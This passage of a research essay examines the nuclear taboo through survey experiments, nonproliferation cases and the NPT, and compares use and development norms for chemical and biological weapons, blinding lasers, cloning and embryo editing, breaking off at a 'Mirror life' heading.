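Adding a smaller nuclear option can increase support for nuclear use. After participants in the 2024 Iran experiment had made their first choice, Slovic and colleagues offered them the ground war, a nuclear strike killing 100,000 people and one killing two million together. Among people who had at first considered only the larger strike, support for nuclear use rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, and nearly all of that support went to the smaller strike. Those who chose the smaller strike included 169 people who had rejected nuclear use minutes earlier, one of whom called it "kind of like a bargain". Among people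 who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one hardly changed total support, which went from 31.6 to 32.2 per cent.

This finding is relevant to the Pentagon's plans for more limited nuclear weapons because it suggests that a less destructive option makes nuclear use easier to accept, as both Colby and his critics assume. But the "smaller" strike in the experiment would have killed 100,000 civilians, and the people who chose it were members of an online panel with no responsibility for the result.

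### Russians and the war in Ukraine

Russian leaders have threatened nuclear use repeatedly since 2022, and commentators on Russian television have gone further. If such talk weakens the nuclear taboo, the effect should show among Russians. In June 2024, Smetana and Onderco worked with the Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, to run an experiment with 1,600 people across Russia, reported in *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2024). In one scenario, Russia was about to lose a war in the Baltic states and could strike a NATO base in Poland with a nuclear weapon. Only 29 per cent agreed with the strike, compared with 28 per cent in 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

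Opposition to a nuclear strike on a military target in Ukraine was just as high, at 72 per cent, even though holding back would mean losing Crimea. NATO has no duty to defend Ukraine, so Smetana and Onderco infer that fear of NATO retaliation is not the only reason for the aversion. Support rose to 36 per cent for a demonstration explosion over the Black Sea, but almost two-thirds of Russians still opposed it.

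If people hid their opinions from pollsters out of fear of a repressive state, they probably did so by agreeing with their government's decision to strike. The researchers' own explanation of why the numbers hardly moved is a better reason for caution. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too*, a summary of the study's 2025 journal version, the war made nuclear use seem more normal to Russians but also made them more afraid of NATO's response, and the two effects may have cancelled out. If so, the moral part of the aversion may have weakened while overall aversion stayed the same, and support for nuclear use could rise if the fear faded.

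### Which arguments change minds

In most experiments people answer alone, without the public debate that would surround a real decision. In *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*, Sagan and Valentino (2025) gave Americans messages for and against nuclear use and tested whether each message still had an effect after people read a rebuttal. Most had modest effects that the counter-arguments largely erased. The exception was a warning that American nuclear use might set a precedent and make adversaries more likely to use nuclear weapons in future. It lowered support the most, and the effect survived rebuttal. Legal and moral arguments did much less, according to *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, an account from CISAC, the Stanford research centre that Sagan co-directs.

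The experiment shows which arguments can still win people over, but it is weaker evidence about why existing opponents object. Sagan and Valentino argue that a message works only if it contains something people have not already taken into account. Almost everyone has heard that nuclear weapons are terrible, and the people this persuades are probably opposed already. The results therefore don't establish that Americans care about their own safety but not about right and wrong.

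### Do officials listen?

Public opinion can restrain a government from using nuclear weapons only if officials pay attention to it, and until recently the evidence that they do came mostly from archives. In *Atomic Responsiveness* (2025), Michal Smetana, Lauren Sukin, Stephen Herzog and Marek Vranka tested directly whether officials respond to public opinion, using British members of parliament and government employees from Britain and the United States. They gave participants different information about how much the public supported nuclear strikes in three hypothetical crises.

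Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* examines the effect of public support in three hypothetical crises. In the first, Iran had carried out a chemical attack. Participants who read that the public favoured a nuclear response were significantly more willing to endorse one and more likely to believe that their country's leader would order it. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Public support influenced British officials but had no statistically significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the third, India and Pakistan were in a confrontation, and all the groups found India's nuclear threats more credible if the Indian public strongly supported them.

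Public opinion restrained Dulles and Eisenhower, but this experiment indicates that it can also make officials more willing to use nuclear weapons, and that its influence is greatest on first use, the act that the taboo is supposed to forbid. A poll showing wide support for a nuclear strike might therefore weaken the restraint it was meant to measure. However, the officials were only giving opinions, and nobody knows how much a poll would influence a president in a real crisis.

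Surveys of the public are also a poor guide to what officials think. Peace Research Center Prague's *Elite-public gaps in support for nuclear and chemical strikes* reports that Smetana, Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf found large differences between elites and citizens in their support for such strikes. Pauly's wargames offer more direct evidence about officials, but the records are decades old.

### Do these answers measure a taboo?

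People's general principles often conflict with their judgments about specific cases. In a June 2023 poll of 27,250 people in 24 countries, 45 per cent strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons can be morally justified. The share was 25 per cent in India, 38 per cent in the United States, 62 per cent in Italy and 70 per cent in Slovakia. Large majorities also supported a treaty banning the weapons. Yet 53 per cent of the whole sample would approve if the United States used nuclear weapons after a conventional attack on one of its allies.

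Some of this opposition may be insincere. In *When Foreign Countries Push the Button* (2024), Joshua Schwartz found that Americans are much more likely to call nuclear use unacceptable when an adversary does it than when their own government does. If people apply a norm mainly to their enemies, it will not restrain their own leaders much.

Defenders of the taboo can answer that the scenarios are biased toward nuclear use. In the Iran experiments, the bomb is sure to shorten the war, and usually to save every American soldier still at risk. The studies of nuclear options in Vietnam and Iraq showed that real leaders have had no such assurance. Charli Carpenter, Alexander Montgomery and Alexandria Nylen argue in *Breaking Bad?* (2021) that survey experiments can prime Americans to support war crimes by presenting an atrocity as one of two reasonable choices, in a story where nobody objects to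 it.

Another reply is that, in Tannenwald's theory, the taboo can constrain people who do not share it, so a citizen's private survey answer is weak evidence about the norm. This is a fair point, but the officials in her documents often said they feared public revulsion. If most of the public would approve of nuclear use, part of the constraint was a mistaken belief about other people, and a leader with good polling could discover the mistake.

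The scenarios show fairly consistently which details change people's answers, but they do not show what people would do in a war. Many Americans will accept nuclear use if it saves enough American lives, so that part of the public does not hold a taboo in the strict sense. Most also dislike the weapon itself, more than its stated death toll and chance of success can explain, which fits a norm of moderate strength.

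### Is the aversion weakening?

Few researchers have repeated the same questions with a similar sample, which is necessary to measure a trend. The Russian study, which did this, found no change between 2021 and 2024. American results are harder to compare. Support for killing two million Iranians was lower in 2024 than in the 2017 study, but the later participants came from a different panel. They also had to state a preference, whereas the 2017 figure of nearly 60 per cent measures approval. The low support for nuclear strikes in the East China Sea experiment doesn't show a trend either, because the enemies in that scenario had nuclear weapons.

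*Investigating the strength of the "nuclear taboo" after Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, presented at a British International Studies Association conference in June 2026, should give a better answer. Researchers repeated experiments from before the invasion with 13,200 people in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India, and combined the results to see whether attitudes had shifted. The conference abstract describes the design but not the findings.

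On the related question of where to keep the weapons, Onderco, Smetana and Tom Etienne found in 2022 that the German and Dutch publics had gone from opposing to supporting NATO nuclear weapons on their soil. This is a shift in attitudes to possession and protection, and people can want a deterrent without wanting anyone to use it. The little comparable evidence on use itself shows stable attitudes. But all the American surveys on Iran predate the war that the United States was fighting there by October 2026, and it is unclear whether Americans would answer the same way now that the scenario is less hypothetical.

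## Why have most states that could build nuclear weapons not done so?

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than experts once expected. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote that so far every country physically able to make its own atomic weapons had done so. Three years later President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have them by the 1970s. Carl Robichaud writes in the magazine Asterisk that Kennedy was relying on a secret study from his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which listed eight more states that might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. China, India and Israel have it today. South Africa built six weapons and destroyed them, and the other four never built any.

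Technical difficulty explains little of this restraint. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build the bomb in a crash programme. Most chose not to, which may mean that a development norm (a norm against having the weapons at all) exists alongside the norm against using them. They may also have had no need for the bomb, or feared the consequences of trying to get it.

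### Counting programmes

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored starting a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one, and 10 that acquired a deliverable weapon. The 10 are today's nuclear-armed states and South Africa.

Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which draws on Bleek's data, classes a country as "considering" nuclear weapons if its leaders examine whether they could and should acquire them but have no dedicated programme. A country is "pursuing" them if it has an active programme to get them or to be able to build them at short notice. It "possesses" them once it has a device it can deliver, even if it has not tested one. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine do not count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

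By this count, 21 countries showed interest in nuclear weapons but never got one, and 14 of them never launched a programme. Most therefore stopped early, at the stage of cabinet discussions and feasibility studies. These leave less evidence than reactors do, so the numbers are uncertain. Another summary of Bleek's paper gives 16 programmes instead of 17, and Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, record no programme in Australia or Egypt.

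### Security, politics and symbols

When Sagan wrote, most specialists thought it obvious that states seek nuclear weapons if they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in any other way, and otherwise do without them. Sagan calls this the security model. In this model, a strong state responds to a rival's bomb by building its own, while a weak one looks for a nuclear-armed ally, though it will wonder whether the ally would risk retaliation on its behalf. Each new arsenal threatens another state. China's first test in 1964 gave India a reason to build a bomb, and India's test in 1974 gave Pakistan one. The model explains restraint without appealing to morality. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, quote a Brazilian navy minister of the early 1980s: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats."

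The model is easy to apply in hindsight, because almost every state has had an enemy that could explain building a bomb and an ally or period of calm that could explain not building one. Sagan proposed two other models. In one, the domestic politics model, nuclear weapons serve interests inside the state. Scientists want budgets, officers want a new weapon and politicians want votes, and a programme goes ahead if they form a winning coalition. It ends when that coalition loses, even if the foreign threat is unchanged.

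In the norms model, a government builds or renounces the bomb because of what the choice signifies about the country's identity. That meaning can change. When France tested its first bomb in 1960, nuclear weapons were a mark of a modern great power. By the early 1990s, with the NPT widely accepted, a new nuclear-armed state would have been grouped with Iraq and North Korea. This is the constitutive effect that Tannenwald describes for the taboo on use, applied to possession.

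Sagan concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly. Later scholars have mostly refined one of the three.

### Protection and punishment

Debs and Monteiro developed the security model by asking which states could build a bomb without being stopped. A weak state with a powerful enemy has the most to gain from nuclear weapons, but the enemy may attack before they are ready, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A strong state can deter such an attack but often has less need of the bomb. A state with a powerful ally can build one safely, but will do so only if it doubts that the ally would defend all its interests. Few states have both a strong enough motive to build the bomb and a good enough chance of succeeding. A state's doubt about its ally is hard to measure. In *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix*, Monteiro and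 Debs (2014) use formal defensive alliances to help decide which side a superpower was on, but the text of a treaty does not show how much leaders trusted it.

In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015), Gene Gerzhoy argues that protection may not be enough, since an ally can accept it and build a bomb anyway. The protector has to make its protection conditional, by threatening to leave if the ally continues its weapons program and promising to stay if it stops. The threat is strongest against an ally that could not defend itself alone.

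Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) argues that the threat of economic sanctions has deterred countries from starting nuclear weapons programs. From the late 1970s, American law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sought the means to make bomb fuel. Governments that depended on the United States could foresee the penalty and never started, so sanctions were imposed mainly on those that had decided they could bear them. Miller argues that sanctions therefore look less effective than they are, because the visible cases are countries like North Korea and Pakistan, which built the bomb despite them. Reviewers in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, credited Miller with showing where to look for an effect that is otherwise very hard to observe.

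The argument also explains Miller's finding that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek a bomb, even though reactors make one technically easier to build. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) gives two reasons. A secret weapons effort is more likely to be detected in a country with a civilian programme, and sanctions do that country more harm.

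### Trade, leaders and social pressure

In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), Etel Solingen traces nuclear decisions to how leaders stay in power. She argues that governments whose support depends on exports and foreign investment avoid nuclear weapons because seeking them would threaten both, while governments that rely on protected industries and nationalist appeals have less to lose. She uses this difference to explain why most of East Asia abstained while several Middle Eastern governments tried to build weapons.

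Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), puts more weight on individual leaders. Those most likely to want the bomb are what he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their nation as locked in conflict with an enemy and as that enemy's equal. They want the weapon out of fear, and their pride makes them sure they can build and manage it. Such leaders are rare, which would explain why few states have nuclear weapons.

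Maria Rost Rublee's *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009) makes the fullest case that norms explain this restraint. She distinguishes three groups of leaders. Some come to believe that nuclear weapons are wrong or useless, some still see their value but conform to win approval or avoid disgrace, and some imitate a state they admire. The NPT encourages restraint in all three groups because it made abstention the normal choice and gave governments regular occasions to praise or criticise one another. Only leaders in the first group would be likely to continue to abstain if everyone else's opinion changed.

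### Six cases

Sweden is the hardest case to explain by security alone. It was outside NATO, close to the Soviet Union and technically able to build a bomb, and in the 1950s its military commanders wanted one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, with the party's women's federation strongly opposed, and the government postponed a decision while research continued. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968 and ended the remaining weapons research in 1972. Cole, in *Atomic Bombast*, concludes that politics, not technology, ended the programme, and calls the 1972 decision more of a moratorium than an eternal ban. Tannenwald points out that Sweden and Switzerland both abstained without an American guarantee, though both had once assumed they would acquire nuclear weapons as simply the latest military technology. Sweden had secretly prepared to receive Western help in a war, which partly supports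 the security account. But these informal preparations fell well short of an alliance, and the domestic fight is much better documented than any Swedish confidence in American rescue.

Gerzhoy built his argument on West Germany, the case that fits it best. Chancellor Adenauer promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on German soil, but in 1957 and 1958 his government discussed producing them jointly with France and Italy. West Germany depended on American troops, and the United States used that dependence to make it give up the option. Norms may have made this easier, since memories of the Nazi period made other countries fear a German bomb and many Germans protested against nuclear weapons. Domestic politics affected when West Germany signed the NPT. The previous coalition had hesitated, and Willy Brandt signed it in November 1969, within weeks of becoming chancellor.

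Public aversion to nuclear weapons, American protection and dependence on trade all discouraged Japan from building them for decades. Japan is often cited as proof of a norm because of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but we cannot tell from its abstention which of these factors was necessary. Its leaders were less certain than its public that Japan should abstain. In December 1964, two months after China's first test, Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that if others had nuclear weapons, it was only common sense to have them oneself. In 1967 he announced the Three Non-Nuclear Principles, under which Japan would not possess, produce or admit nuclear weapons, but he soon made clear that Japan also relied on the American nuclear deterrent. A secret study for his government found that a Japanese arsenal would be costly and would isolate the country.

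The security model explains both South Africa's decision to build nuclear weapons and its decision to disarm. President F. W. de Klerk told parliament in 1993 that Soviet expansion, the Cuban troops who arrived in Angola from 1975, and the country's isolation had made a deterrent necessary. According to Sagan, the government planned to reveal the weapons if Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, and if necessary test one over the ocean, to shock the United States into intervening. By 1989 the threat had almost disappeared, and the weapons were gone by 1991. But white rule was also coming to an end, and de Klerk's government may not have wanted to leave a bomb to the African National Congress, a reason he was unlikely to give in a speech. He also wanted to end the country's isolation, which joining the NPT helped to do, and the timing of disarmament fits all three explanations.

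Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads from the Soviet Union, and its most likely enemy was Russia. On a strict security account, it should have kept them. But in July 1990, before independence, its parliament had promised that the country would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, partly in reaction to the Chernobyl disaster. The promise is good evidence that identity and norms mattered, since it came before most of the foreign pressure. Yet Ukraine then bargained hard. It did not control the warheads, could not easily maintain them, and badly needed Western money. In 1994 it agreed to give them up in return for aid and for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia that were weaker than a defence guarantee. The norm helped make giving them up look like the respectable choice, but it is hard to argue that it was enough alone.

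Libya joined the NPT in 1975 but kept trying to get the bomb, so its membership shows little about its beliefs. Muammar Qaddafi renounced the programme in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq and two months after a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya was intercepted. Supporters of the war credited the invasion. Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock, in *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), give more weight to years of sanctions and negotiation, and to an economy that needed foreign investment, which also supports Solingen's argument. Qaddafi wanted international acceptance, as Rublee would expect, but he had been willing to do without it for three decades.

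Norms mattered most in Sweden and in Ukraine's first decision, and least in Libya. In West Germany and Japan, both the norm and the alliance contributed to restraint. None of the six is a clear example of a state that refused the bomb on principle even though it badly needed one, could easily have built it and faced no penalty for doing so.

### Did the treaty make the difference?

The NPT grew from 57 members at the end of 1970 to 191, and Knox and Squassoni (2021) report that most observers credit it with the pivotal role in halting the spread of nuclear weapons. Sceptics think the treaty mainly attracts states that don't want the bomb anyway, while states that do want it stay out or cheat. The treaty also has no enforcement mechanism of its own.

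*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the treaty has at least made proliferation harder to carry out and easier to stop. Members without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These inspections have failed badly at times. In 1991 Iraq, a member, turned out to have a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency considers enough for one weapon. The IAEA then began to look for undeclared sites as well as checking declared ones. No country has produced a nuclear weapon while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and North Korea withdrew three years before its first test.

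Inspections raise the chance of getting caught, so they would deter even a leader who had no moral objection to the bomb. So even if the treaty works, it may not work through a norm. The norm probably helps indirectly, because when nearly every state accepts inspectors, one that refuses looks guilty.

Statistical studies disagree about whether joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes states less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Of the 13 listed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. In the most careful study, published in 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year, then compared members with non-members that were otherwise very similar. The estimated chance of pursuing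 nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members.

A gap of that size could appear even if the treaty had no effect. Suppose any state that wants the bomb has a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing it in a given year, whether or not it has signed. If every non-member wants the bomb but only one member in six does, the rate among members will be about 1.1 per cent. Fuhrmann and Lupu matched countries to avoid this problem, but they could match only on what they could measure, and governments that want nuclear weapons have good reason to hide it. Their tests suggest a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse the result. The treaty therefore probably has a real effect, though its size is much less certain.

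The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely in 1995, but this is also weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. *A subtle call to greatness* attributes the extension to American dominance after the Cold War, which let the United States entrench a regime that many states considered unjust. Some governments may have complied because resisting was pointless.

### When protection is in doubt

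If the security account is right, allies of the United States should become more interested in building their own nuclear weapons when they lose faith in its protection. A deeply held norm should keep them from doing so. Since 2025, several allies have had reason to doubt that protection.

South Korea shows that public support for a bomb can stay high for years without the government building one. In *The five countries that could go nuclear next* (Monks, 2026), the analyst Taehwa Hong puts support for an independent arsenal at 70 to 80 per cent for more than a decade. A 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, found 76 per cent. A popular taboo on possession is therefore not what restrains the government. Hong lists more practical restraints. South Korea would have to leave the NPT, risk sanctions on its trade-dependent economy, strain the US alliance it wants to reinforce,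 and perhaps push Japan to follow. Officials and experts seem to weigh these costs more heavily than the public does. When Victor Cha surveyed South Korean specialists for a 2024 CSIS report, 53 per cent opposed acquiring nuclear weapons and 34 per cent supported it. Hong thinks the country is most likely to move closer to a bomb through peaceful enrichment without building one, unless the United States withdraws more forces or its nuclear protection.

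In Japan, the debate is still over whether to discuss nuclear weapons at all. Defence minister Shinjiro Koizumi said in a television interview on 28 September 2026 that not being allowed to discuss the matter was at odds with his "sense of crisis". Muzaffar (2026) reports in *Japan says it's time for 'taboo-free' discussions about acquiring nuclear weapons* that he wanted Japan to discuss its nuclear policy "without taboos", including its non-nuclear principles, but said the government was not committing itself to any policy. People's Daily Online's *Beware the dangerous signals of Japan's nuclear "unshackling"* (2026), a hostile commentary, says he made a similar call on 17 July. He repeated it on 3 November. The mayor of Nagasaki has called nuclear weapons an "absolute evil".

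Paul's test for a real taboo was that people may not even discuss breaking it. By that test, Koizumi's complaint is evidence that Japan had something like a taboo on possession, and his freedom to keep making it is evidence that the taboo is weakening. The government's next steps matter more. Xinhua's *Japan defense chief renews calls for debate on reviewing non-nuclear principles* (2026) cites Japanese reports that the government may change the wording on the principles in its security documents by the end of the year. If Japan admitted American weapons, it would give up one principle to strengthen its protection and could still object to a Japanese bomb, whereas producing its own weapons would mean rejecting the norm.

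European governments have mostly looked for more protection. In March 2025 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, opened a debate on whether the French deterrent could cover other European countries, and that July Britain and France agreed to coordinate their nuclear forces. Polish leaders have gone further in their statements. Monks reports that President Karol Nawrocki said in February that he would support developing an independent deterrent, that Prime Minister Donald Tusk, usually a fierce opponent of his, expressed similar views, and that polls show majority support. Nawrocki added that Poland should proceed "in full respect of all international regulations", although the NPT forbids a member like Poland to build a bomb. That he added this suggests he still felt bound by the norm.

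Experimental evidence also supports the security account, though the effect is small. In a survey experiment with foreign policy elites in sixteen European NATO countries, American threats to abandon allies that did not spend more on defence increased support for acquiring nuclear weapons. Unconditional signs of a weaker commitment increased it more. The difference also fits Gerzhoy's argument, since a conditional threat leaves the ally a way to keep its protection.

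The 2026 NPT review conference tested what states get in return for staying in the treaty. Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes how the final draft declared that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. On 22 May the conference's president, Do Hung Viet, gave up on a consensus document and called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". Delegates still expressed general support for the treaty, and none based their case on a right to build the bomb, so the stated norm survived. The material case for obeying it looks worse, because Iran was attacked while a member, Russia invaded Ukraine after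 Ukraine gave up its warheads, and NATO helped overthrow Qaddafi eight years after he disarmed. No one has attacked North Korea since it left the treaty and built a bomb.

So far, doubts about protection have changed what governments say far more than what they do. None of these American allies is known to have begun a weapons programme. The norm may explain this, but most of them still have American protection, and all would face serious consequences for leaving the treaty. Robichaud notes that a year after India's 1974 test the CIA listed ten countries that might build the bomb next, and only a few states have built it since.

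Sagan noted in 1996 that two ways of keeping allies non-nuclear, American security guarantees and the norm against using nuclear weapons, could conflict. The United States reassures its allies by promising to use nuclear weapons to defend them if it must, and that promise weakens the claim that nobody should ever use them. The smaller nuclear weapons Colby proposes are meant to make American threats more believable. If they do, they could make South Korea and Poland less interested in building their own bombs, but they could also make the first use of a nuclear weapon easier to imagine.

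## Is developing a technology harder to stigmatize than using it?

In 1953, when Dulles complained of a taboo on atomic weapons, the world had fewer than 2,000 of them. By 1986 it had about 70,000. The norm against using nuclear weapons grew stronger over those three decades, but it did not stop governments from building more. Governments have since dismantled most of these weapons, and about 12,000 remain.

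Superpower rivalry explains most of the nuclear build-up, but a norm against use can also make possession look safe. People who believe that nobody will ever fire a weapon have less reason to object when a government keeps it, and every year without nuclear war becomes an argument for keeping the arsenal.

A norm against using a weapon may also win support because it still allows states to possess the weapon. Delegates at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922 agreed to ban the use of poison gas. According to Price and Tannenwald in *Norms and Deterrence*, they agreed partly because the ban would not prevent their countries from preparing for gas warfare.

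### Why development is harder to condemn

The whole world would know about a nuclear attack within hours, and would probably know who had ordered it. Critics of a weapons programme have much less to point to. The programme can run for years in many laboratories, and there may be no single day when anyone clearly does something wrong. Governments can hide the work. Even when they don't, its purpose may be unclear, since vaccine plants and germ weapons plants need much of the same equipment. The benefits also tend to come before the harm, so a researcher can show a new drug or a published discovery while critics have only a forecast and no victims to photograph.

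However, a use norm can't prevent accidents, because it restrains only people who are deciding whether to use the technology. Let *d* be the chance that somebody develops a dangerous microbe, *u* the chance that someone then releases it on purpose, and *a* the chance that it then escapes. If *u* and *a* are small, the chance of a disaster is roughly *d* × (*u* + *a*). A use norm lowers only *u*. If *u* and *a* are both 2 per cent, full compliance with a use norm halves the danger, while full compliance with a development norm eliminates it.

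The difficulty is getting everyone to obey. Suppose 20 laboratories could make the microbe, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 per cent.

### Chemical weapons

The norm against chemical weapons at first covered only their use, and took almost a century to extend to possession. In 1899 the Hague Conference banned the use of shells that spread asphyxiating gas, although nobody had yet developed one. Delegates agreed largely because they thought the ban unimportant. Germany released chlorine gas from cylinders in 1915 and argued that this was no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery.

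The early ban had failed, but it helped diplomats in the 1920s present new bans as restating an old rule. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the diplomats would have agreed on any new ban without it. Luck also helped, because chemical companies and gas warfare departments had exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and budgets, and the resulting public fear led to demands for prohibition. At the Washington conference, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a complete ban on its use. The Washington treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the 1925 Geneva Protocol.

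The Geneva Protocol banned using chemical weapons in war but allowed states to make and store them. Many governments joined on condition that they could still use them in retaliation. The norm against use nevertheless had some effect on preparations. Armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare in the Second World War, and Price and Tannenwald attribute this partly to legal and moral opposition, which had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. The nuclear taboo had no comparable effect on the American armed forces, which prepared fully for nuclear war.

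The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993, bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them. It provides for inspections and deals with ambiguity by defining a chemical weapon by its purpose, so chlorine is legal in a waterworks and illegal in a bomb. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and in 2023 inspectors confirmed that the last of it had been destroyed. No other campaign has extended a norm against use to possession so completely, though by 1993 the Cold War was over and the largest owners had little use left for their stocks. Several Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel could keep its nuclear ones. They disputed who may own such weapons but did not defend using them.

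Syria tested both norms. In August 2013, a sarin attack on Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus, killed hundreds of people. Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, argued that the reaction had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, the public outcry was wide, and Syria joined the convention and then surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* lists evidence against this view. The United States, Britain and France did not carry out the strikes they had discussed, the UN Security Council failed to agree on how to assign blame for the attack, and prosecutions looked unlikely.

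Later events mostly supported the sceptics. International investigators found that the Syrian government dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again in 2017, at Khan Shaykhun. It had therefore kept or remade some of what it claimed to have given up. The United States did strike Syria in 2017, and again in 2018 with Britain and France. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* notes that states have used the weapons in almost every decade since their invention, and that the weapons have recently returned as tools of war, terror and assassination.

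Price would answer that violators still hide what they do. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he says that earlier users of chemical weapons helped mark them as aberrant by refusing to admit using them. Iraq, for example, did not admit using gas against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s, and even then said it supported the general rule. But the Syrian government's denials did not protect Syrians under attack. Price's claim is also too easy to defend, because if both obedience and secret violation strengthen a norm, only open and unashamed use could count against it.

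### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, including their development. President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. His advisers considered germ weapons unreliable, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The treaty allows work for protective and other peaceful purposes, and it has no inspectors.

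The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and was one of its three custodians, with the United States and Britain. Soon after signing, the Soviet government greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. Western governments suspected this but had no proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

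In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Obeying the 1972 ban on developing biological weapons would have prevented the deaths, but obeying the 1925 ban on using them would not have, because nobody had decided to use a weapon.

The convention may even have made cheating more attractive, since a government that cheats gains more when its rivals have disarmed. Without inspections, neither side could reassure the other, and some Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

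### Blinding lasers

Diplomats often cite blinding lasers as a weapon that governments banned before any army had deployed it widely. By the early 1990s several countries were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers from a distance, and in 1995 a Chinese company was offering one for sale. Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban for years, arguing that permanent blindness was unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war already prohibited. The Pentagon, which had resisted, changed its policy in September 1995, and governments adopted the ban in October.

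The ban on blinding lasers is narrower than its reputation suggests. It forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, but not to develop or own them. It also exempts blindness caused incidentally by other military lasers, so armies kept their range-finders, target markers and "dazzlers", which blind people temporarily. The design they gave up had few special advantages. The ban is still an encouraging example of early action, because in 1995 hardly any officers had built a career on blinding lasers and few factories depended on them.

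### Cloned and edited children

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. Many governments soon banned human reproductive cloning, which would produce a child with nearly the same genes as an existing person. But governments could not agree on a global treaty, because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the UN General Assembly instead adopted a non-binding declaration, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions.

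Nobody has shown that a cloned human exists. A company linked to a religious sect said in 2002 that it had produced one, but it offered no proof. Technical difficulty partly explains this restraint, though less so since Chinese scientists cloned two monkeys in 2018. But they transferred 79 embryos into surrogates to get two healthy births, a failure rate that almost no doctor or parent would accept. Few people want a clone anyway, and infertile couples have other treatments, so the stigma against human cloning has never been tested against strong demand.

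Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations can inherit, has more potential customers because it might prevent some genetic diseases. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment almost at once, and in 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* (Baylis et al., 2020) found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo.

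The response was severe, but it came after the births. Several foreign scientists had known of the plan and had not raised a public alarm. People were also shocked by a visible act, the birth of two children. Many laboratories had edited human embryos without implanting them, and some countries permit this, so the norm is firmer against one use of the technique than against its development.

Many critics objected mainly that the procedure was premature and unsafe. A norm based on that objection weakens as the technology improves. By 2025 American start-ups, including Preventive, were raising money for research on editing embryos.

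### Mirror life

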